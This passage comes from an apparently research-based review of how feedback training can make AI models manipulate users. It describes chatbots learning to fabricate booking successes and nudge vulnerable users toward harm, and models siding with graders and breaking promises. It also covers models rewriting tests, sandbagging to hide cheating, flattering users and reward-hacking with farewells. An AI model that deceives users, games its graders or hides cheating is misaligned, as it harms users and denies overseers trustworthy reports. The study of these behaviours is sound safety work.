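Two precautions helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of human judgments about harmlessness. This barely reduced the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. The chatbot seems to have learned to answer questions like those in the safety examples, while still learning from user feedback how to treat gullible patients.

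The second precaution was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried versions of this filter with a generic instruction, a set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, as well as one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked well everywhere.

The filter failed in different ways. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After ordinary feedback training, the chatbot claimed to have found an available pass and made up a price of $50. After training with the filter, it agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter missed many such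 conversations, although its instructions stated that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deception.

In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful, even though it trained only on borderline conversations that had passed the filter. Removing the harmful conversations is not enough if the more indulgent of two acceptable replies keeps getting the better rating, because training can then make the model more and more indulgent, until it gives replies that the filter would reject.

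Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to notice anything. Two of the tests in the table measure how far a user's stated opinion sways the model, first on quiz answers and then in comments on a piece of work such as a poem. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three:

| Chatbot | Quiz answers | Comments on work | Toxicity |
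|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better than the original model. The one with added safety data scored clearly better than the original on all three tests but was still harmful in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on these tests would have thought the precaution had worked. The tests missed the harmful behavior because they didn't contain the cues that triggered it. The behavior did carry over from the situations used in training to new topics, and sometimes to other settings. For example, the chatbot trained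 to give bad advice also lied consistently about bookings.

A model judge that reads conversations from the training setting can detect open encouragement of drug use or violence, but it often misses subtle nudging. Outside evaluators usually can't run this check because they lack access to those conversations.

Asking the chatbot to explain itself would not have helped much either. When Williams and colleagues gave trained chatbots a private scratchpad and told them to examine their motives, the chatbots occasionally wrote about exploiting a user's weakness. Far more often, they gave elaborate reasons why the harmful advice was good for the user. Training had not rewarded these justifications, because it never involved a scratchpad. The researchers pressed the chatbots hard to state their motives, and the written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbots reached their answers. Still, the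 result can be explained without assuming that the chatbots planned to manipulate anyone.

### How far the simulated users resemble real ones

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their settings are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and users who follow harmful advice consistently enjoy the result. They simulated the users because repeatedly deploying the chatbots to collect ratings from real people would have been expensive and, with subjects like drug use, ethically doubtful.

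Their defense is that they set out to show that such behavior can emerge in plausible conditions, and did not try to estimate how often it does. They add that the 2% result lowers the bar, since the simulated feedback only has to resemble that of a small minority. They also give several reasons to expect flawed feedback from real people:

- People like to have their opinions confirmed.
- They rate a reply before its consequences arrive.
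- They can't see everything the chatbot does.
- A few may deliberately reward bad behavior.

In a study by Wen and colleagues, ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

The defense is strongest for deception. Nobody can rate a failure they don't know about, so the booking result can occur even with users who aren't especially gullible, as long as the tool sometimes fails and users give their ratings before they find out. For pleasing, the defense depends on some users rewarding encouragement of their worst impulses, which seems very likely. It is weakest for changing a user, because the researchers decided that harmful actions would improve the user's mood, much as the designers of the recommender simulations decided how articles change readers. If skipping medication usually made people feel ill or guilty by the next message, the same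 training would reward warnings. The revised paper acknowledges that targeting people who would enjoy the harmful action depends on how predictable their reactions are and on what the chatbot knows about them.

Results from simulated users may also not hold for real ones. The language model playing the user had fixed weights, so only its input text changed during a conversation. A real patient would carry the experience into later conversations and habits. That could increase the agent's reward for influencing users, or it could lead to bad ratings later, which a two-reply conversation leaves out.

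### A model that follows its grader

In the chatbot experiments, the agent learns which replies users like, but it doesn't need to know that anyone is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether training also makes a model act on its beliefs about the grader. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards.

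Ordinary behavior can't reveal this, because a model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader do the same thing whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made models believe that they disagree. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks which implied, for example, that the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If f is one of the two styles, then

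grader gap = (how often the model uses f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (how often it uses f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. The parties' disagreement matters because, in early trials where the documents gave only one party's preference, models tended to assume everyone else shared it.

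The team applied this to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model at later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This trend was clear on some tests and weak or mixed on others. The model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so it had not just become more obedient to whatever it had read.

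The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also covers honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it could finish the task only by using it. The documents implied either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
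|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

The method also gave sensible results on models whose habits the team already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests. That version's average grader gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For a version of Kimi K2.5 that seemed to have absorbed the cheating less deeply, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues caution that the o3 trend comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and that training on the documents may have had side effects.

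This is evidence that a model can pay attention to its judge, but not that it alters the judge. The researchers changed what the model believed about the grader, and the model changed its behavior to match, but nothing it did could change what the grader rewarded. The late model broke its promise least often when it believed the grader valued honesty, so a grader with good standards would have made it behave well while it was being graded.

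Attention to the grader still matters, because a model that works toward the grader's verdict rather than toward the task has a reason to change the grader if that is easier. Højmark and colleagues mention that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process, but their experiment doesn't test this.

### Tampering with the feedback channel

Direct evidence of tampering comes from experiments designed to make it possible. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that began with sycophancy and progressed to more serious ways of gaming a reward. They tested whether a model that had learned the milder tricks would go on to tamper with its own reward. Some did, but Williams and colleagues stress that the tampering required a carefully designed sequence of tasks and happened very rarely.

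Redwood's cheating models show that tampering can also become a habit. Their training rewarded any program that passed a set of automatic tests, without checking how it passed, and both models learned to change the tests. This counts as altering a judge rather than fooling it, because the altered tests could pass a program that had failed the original ones. The models needed only write access to the test files and a training process that didn't penalize changing them, so they could do this without understanding people.

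Reports from developers and outside evaluators describe a good deal of cheating in ordinary training and testing, but most of it stops short of this. By 2025, several had described models gaming their programming tests during training. Højmark and colleagues collect more recent findings, which concern different things:

- Awareness of the grader: Anthropic found internal signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.
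- Reading the grader: stages of the o3 run searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking.
- Cheating on the task: METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Some of the cheating extracted information about hidden tests.
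- Hiding the cheating: Anthropic described a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

None of these findings measures how often models alter the feedback channel. A model that reads a hidden test or copies its answers gets a score it doesn't deserve, but the test would still score the next model accurately. The 5% and the one third are therefore not estimates of tampering. Denison and colleagues' very rare cases don't provide a current estimate either, because their models are more than two years old and had far less practice at acting on computers. How often a present-day agent would tamper probably depends a great deal on its access, which ranged here from opening the grader (the o3 stages) to rewriting it (Redwood's models).

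## Experiments with people: how contact with AI changes later preferences

In all the simulations, researchers decided in advance how people would change. Experiments with people can test those assumptions, and by late 2026 several teams had run large experiments of this kind. They randomly assigned participants to different chatbots, or to either a chatbot or a human partner, and then asked what they believed and wanted. None of the teams trained an agent to exploit the changes they observed, but the experiments provide some evidence on whether people change, whether the change lasts until they next judge the agent, and whether it then raises the agent's score. An agent can benefit from changing people only if all three happen.

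People may change their answers on a questionnaire without changing their preferences, since θ covers what people believe as well as what they like. Someone who tries a Korean restaurant for the first time and returns a week later may have wanted a good dinner all along and learned that this restaurant serves one.

### Five minutes with a sympathetic partner

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that people's choice of whom to confide in depends partly on whom they last confided in. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a human or AI partner, regardless of preference, and told participants which kind they had. Each pair chatted by text for five minutes.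 The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and human and AI partners received the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic.

Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked with an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human. The effect appeared whether people had initially wanted an AI or a human.

The gap seems to show that AI conversations win people over, but the participants' initial choices suggest a different explanation. The table uses the paper's counts for the 944 people in the final analysis:

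| Partner | Wanted an AI beforehand | Would choose an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Support for AI barely rose among people who talked with one, but fell by about 17 percentage points among those who talked with a person. Most of the gap comes from people who became more favorable toward human strangers. Support was measured with two slightly different questions, one about the experience participants had just recalled and one about a future experience, so the small rise means little.

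Much of this looks like learning. Participants expected a human listener to be more judgmental than an AI. Those who then talked with a human stranger found their partner much less judgmental than they had expected, though no more supportive.

People who talked with an AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Those who had initially wanted a human now rated the AI's support as highly as the people who chose AI had rated it beforehand. It is less clear that they had learned something, because "support" can mean either comfort or care. People are good judges of whether a conversation comforts them, but five minutes of fluent sympathy could mislead them about whether someone cares about them.

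In these experiments, participants rated the AI above a human partner only if they had wanted an AI. A language model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the participant had wanted an AI, so the difference in ratings seems to come from the participants. An agent might therefore get better ratings for the same replies if it first led people to prefer AI. The experiments did not test this, and people who arrive with that preference may differ from people who acquire it.

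Participants made their second choice right after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. The human option was also a stranger, whereas most people with something to confide could consider a friend, partner or relative.

### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues addressed some of these problems in a 28-day study with OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and, in a separate question, whether they would choose a human. The percentages who would choose each can therefore add up to more than 100.

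| Topics | Would choose an AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All 981 participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Familiarity with ChatGPT can't explain why the personal group became more willing to confide in it, because the non-personal group used it just as regularly and showed no such increase. The groups differed at the outset despite the random assignment. Allowing for that, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high after personal conversations as after non-personal ones. The fall in willingness to choose a human was clear only in the personal group.

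However, the contrast between topics doesn't show whether people learned something or changed their preferences. Only those who discussed their worries with ChatGPT found out what that was like, so both explanations predict the pattern in the table.

The study also gives little evidence of how long the change lasts, because the final survey came at the end of a month of daily use. It recorded whom people said they would turn to rather than whom they later did. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis covers the 981 who met its requirements, including regular use of the chatbot. These people may have liked the chatbot more than those who dropped out.

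The transcripts show that participants were more likely to end up choosing AI if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or expressed affection. This may have influenced their choice, but the researchers did not randomly assign how often ChatGPT did so, and people who already leaned toward AI may have confided more and so received more validation.

Even brief contact with a chatbot may change what people consider acceptable. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One version had no information about the participant, another could draw on earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a survey. Participants' sense of closeness to the chatbot and their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose at similar rates with all three, so repeated contact seems to have mattered more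 than personalization. By the end, participants found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking other people for advice.

A view about what is acceptable for people in general seems closer to a value than a view about whether a product works does. But every group used a chatbot during the five days, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the conversations and how much came from answering the same questions again.

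### Warmth that wears off

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how friendly a chatbot was. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers, which they multiplied by a dose λ between −1 and 1 and added to the internal activations of the open model Llama-3.1-70B as it wrote. Positive doses produced what they call relationship-seeking behavior, such as humor, apparent emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user, while negative doses made the model cold and formal.

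In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By session 20, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by about 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by about 0.19. Participants found both equally helpful throughout.

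This matters for training because developers usually collect ratings from people who judge a few answers in a single sitting. Suppose a developer could make a model either warmer or more thorough, and thoroughness always added 7 points (an invented figure). New users would prefer the warmer model, because warmth would add 11 points for them. A month later, the same users would prefer the thorough model, because warmth would add only 4. A reward model trained on first impressions would wrongly rank the warmer model higher, and freezing the reward model would preserve the mistake. In the actual experiment, first impressions exaggerated the benefit of warmth, but the warm versions were still ahead at session 20.

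Released models have also become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, not far below the dose of 0.5 at which participants became most attached. We would expect this trend if developers had trained on first impressions or if they had decided that friendly products sell, and scores from outside the companies can't distinguish between these explanations.

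Participants grew more attached to the warm versions even as they found them less appealing. Each week, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. These ratings were about 6 points higher with the warm versions. They rose over the month with every version, most steeply with the warm ones, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

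This combination is hard to explain as learning. Someone who had discovered that a chatbot was good company should enjoy it at least as much as before, not enjoy it less and miss it more. The average fall in liking and the average rise in sadness could come from different people, so Kirk and colleagues also checked how each person's liking and sadness changed. Liking fell while sadness rose for 23% of people, but about a quarter would show that pattern by chance if the two trends were random and unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked with a warm version rather than a cold one.

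People who had spent the month with a warm version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future. A single session had no such detectable effect a month later, so repetition seems to matter. Nobody followed up with the daily users after the month ended, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

If users rated the agent after each conversation, these changes would lower its score. Over 20 sessions, the warm versions built up a total lead of about 148 points out of a possible 2,000, but this came from users' existing taste for warmth, and the lead shrank as users changed. A company that counted return visits might get a different result, since people who dread losing a chatbot may keep opening it. The experiment couldn't test this because participants were paid to come back.

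### Advice that takes the user's side

People can rate a flattering chatbot highly right away, before they have had time to develop a taste for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), and in a longer version published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what happens when people discuss their conflicts with a chatbot. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the rest.

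In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from an online forum, whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and then read one approving or disapproving reply. The table gives average ratings after approval relative to those after disapproval:

| Participants' rating | Own conflict, live chat | Imagined conflict, one reply |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | 25% higher | 62% higher |
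| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 10% lower | 28% lower |
| Quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 8% higher | 6% higher |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | 9% higher | 6% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received disapproval.

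The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared a flattering model with one that condemned the user, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them humbler. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral model because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral model, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a test with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic model were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than those who talked to the neutral one, and no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blame differs from willingness to apologize, but the result suggests that criticism may account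 for a good part of the earlier effect.

Flattered participants probably had a false belief rather than a new standard. They often described the approving model as objective or fair. If they had known it would approve of whatever they did, many would presumably have discounted its advice. Cheng and colleagues measured everything right after the conversation, so nobody knows whether participants were still as sure of themselves a week later.

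The higher ratings also fit the simpler account of sycophancy, in which raters already liked agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the model they most wanted to keep using. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. All three models were new to the participants, so they seem to have had this preference before the study. Cheng and colleagues argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. Their evidence supports that argument, but it only shows that models are rewarded for satisfying people's existing preferences, not that they are rewarded for changing those preferences.

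A three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 people provides stronger evidence of a change in standards. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with one of the three models, or had no AI conversations. People in the sycophantic group had a weaker preference for seeking advice from friends and family over the AI than people in the neutral group. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social life (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent as much time with others.

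Ibrahim and colleagues interpret this as a change in perception. People who have felt effortlessly understood by a machine may begin to find their friends hard work. That would be a shift in a standard, although the difference is small and the standard applies to friends. Alternatively, the friends may really have become worse company. After an AI assures someone that they are right, they may argue more and apologize less, and a survey of hours spent together would not detect this.

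Users' opinion of the AI itself improved slightly over the three weeks. They felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no record of earlier conversations, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic model. But their mood after conversations stayed level or declined slightly. Whether these changes would improve the agent's score therefore depends on which of them the company asks users about.

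### Quiet persuasion and open persuasion

It is much harder for a chatbot to argue for a political view than to agree with its user, at least if it must argue without attracting attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters who used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, some voters were randomly assigned to a version with hidden instructions. For eight weeks, it argued briefly against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

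| Treatment | Change on a three-question scale | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The 1 point is within the margin of error, and the effect on the three-question scale is only just distinguishable from zero.

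Covert argument had so little effect partly because it rarely happened. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the covert messages, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered them. The messages were also brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Even among people who encountered the covert messages, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

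Users in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they used it no less during the study. Velez and colleagues also had a reward model score quiet and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, and the quiet ones scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Open persuasion is the kind that works, but this result suggests that training on user approval would tend to discourage it.

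This is reassuring about a company that plants a political message in its chatbot, but less so about an agent that changes people because doing so raises its own score. A user's opinion of basic income has little effect on how they rate help with a recipe, so the agent would gain almost nothing by changing it. But a chatbot can be warm or quick to agree in nearly every conversation, instead of one in thirty, and many users like that.

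AI is very persuasive when people sit down to argue with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had strong incentives to win. In conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, AI moved opinions on British policy questions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When participants could give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7. AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides, since it did no better than specially coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length.

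Most of the effect faded. Among people surveyed again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about giving.

In one of Velez and colleagues' preliminary tests, more of the effect remained after a shorter interval. They asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented it favorably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favorable version initially moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.101 three weeks later. How long a change has to last depends on when the person next judges the agent. A change produced by a campaign has to last until election day, but one produced by a chatbot with daily users may only have to last until the next day.

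### Telling a lesson from a new taste

People can sincerely report that they learned something from a conversation when what they learned was false. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in each conversation and checked their accuracy. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive a group of persuaders was than the number of accurate claims. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with people's feeling that they had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

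A better test, the one applied to Bob, is to tell people the facts and ask them again. Cheng and colleagues told participants whether their model had been instructed to agree or disagree, but only after collecting the ratings. Repeating the questions then would have shown how much of the effect depended on believing that the advice was impartial. If participants still felt as sure of themselves and as eager to return to the model, false belief would be a poor explanation for the effect.

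Researchers could apply the same test to beliefs about consciousness. After a month with warm versions of Llama, Kirk and colleagues' participants were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious than participants who used cold versions. Both groups used the same underlying model. Some participants would probably revise their view if they learned that the researchers could turn the model's apparent feelings up or down by changing a single number.

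The test works less well when there is no hidden fact. Participants in the month-long ChatGPT study knew that they were talking to a program, but some still came to prefer it for personal matters. Perhaps they had learned what confiding in it feels like, which they could learn only by trying it. If the experience also changed what they cared about, as L. A. Paul argues parenthood can, giving them facts afterward would not separate that change from what they had learned.

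Changes in people's scores may be more useful for predicting what an agent would gain. The rescoring test that separates a changed judge from a fooled one would measure them. Participants could rate a fixed set of saved conversations before and after a month with a chatbot, and a group without a chatbot would show how much ratings drift anyway. If people who had used a warm chatbot then rated warm replies higher than before, an agent could raise its future score by being warm now.

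None of these experiments did this. Kirk and colleagues came closest by collecting ratings throughout the month, but each participant rated only new conversations with the version they had been using. Participants' ratings fell, which could reflect a change in taste or staler conversations. If their tastes changed, a month of warmth had made them harder to please with warmth, and training an agent on their later ratings would reward warmth less.

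## Deployed systems: chatbots and social media feeds

In the experiments with people, nobody trained an agent on the changes it caused. Companies do retrain their products on what users click and rate, so a deployed system could complete the loop that the formal models describe. The loop has four links:

1. The system influences people.
2. The influence changes how they judge the system.
3. Their changed judgments give the system a higher score.
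4. Training reinforces the behavior that influenced them.

An incident at a company can reveal which signals went into training, but it has no control group. Field experiments on social media do, but most focus on political attitudes rather than the engagement that a feed's algorithm maximizes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday and monitored it over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

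OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

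Changes that are harmless individually can add up. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on signals that favor agreement, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If one change moves 20% of the total weight to the signals that favor agreement, the honest reply still scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change raises their share to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

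OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a release measured it. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good.

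In a shorter statement from that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The episode fits the simpler account of sycophancy, in which raters already liked agreement. User feedback also helped alert OpenAI to the problem within three days, which would be surprising if the update had taught people to want flattery.

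How much the ratings contributed is unknown. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison between models trained with and without the new signal.

### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

Meta has published a comparison of this kind for its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can add a heart to a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts during training, and randomly assigned each user to one. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

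| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% increase is less certain than it looks, because its margin of error reaches almost to zero and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

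The goodbyes are a form of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

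This is good evidence that training on users' reactions can make a deployed chatbot better at getting those reactions. It doesn't show that the chatbot changed its users, because someone who already liked cheerful replies could have given a heart on the first day. Han and colleagues don't report whether the gap between the versions grew as the same users spent more time with them. If it did, that would suggest that people were coming to like the new style.

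### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat, they argued that GPT-4o's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency made it uniquely valuable. OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers, but in January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

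The protesters wanted to keep the versions of GPT-4o that they had used for months. They can't have been defending the April update, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after a few days.

Those months may have changed the users' standards. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. The paper suggests that research on companion chatbots supports interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts, found that about 27% expressed this kind of attachment, such as companionship. But attachment doesn't show that anyone's standards changed, since people also mourn the loss of things that met the standards they already had, such as a café that served what they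 had always liked.

Other protesters had practical reasons. About 13% of the posts in the same study described depending on GPT-4o for things like work. These users had learned its quirks, refined their prompts and built procedures around its output. Losing the model was a setback for them even if its successor was better by the standards they had started with. About two thirds of the posts expressed neither attachment nor practical dependence.

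Many complaints were about OpenAI rather than the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% discussed OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking promises and giving too little notice. People can resent broken promises and short notice even if what they want from a chatbot hasn't changed.

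The loudest users may also have been unrepresentative. When OpenAI (2026) announced the withdrawal, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates the model's appeal, because most users couldn't choose it. OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Even so, we can't tell from the studies of posts how common these feelings were among users in general.

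A small group can still affect how a company trains its models. OpenAI says feedback from the users who wanted GPT-4o back directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and the controls for warmth. This resembles the full loop, since a chatbot won people's affection and their feedback then affected its successors. But OpenAI's staff made these changes deliberately, and they might have made the same ones if these users had already liked warmth before using GPT-4o.

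The second explanation, that users had found something they valued, seems best supported for people who relied on GPT-4o for work. For those attached to it, the posts don't show whether they already had a taste for what it offered or developed one while using it.

### False beliefs and good ratings

Conversation records can show influence more directly than protests can. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

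In one group of about 50 cases, users appeared to adopt elaborate false beliefs, such as that people were conspiring to keep them under surveillance. Some thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most indicated that they still held these beliefs rather than expressing regret. In another group of about 50, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately.

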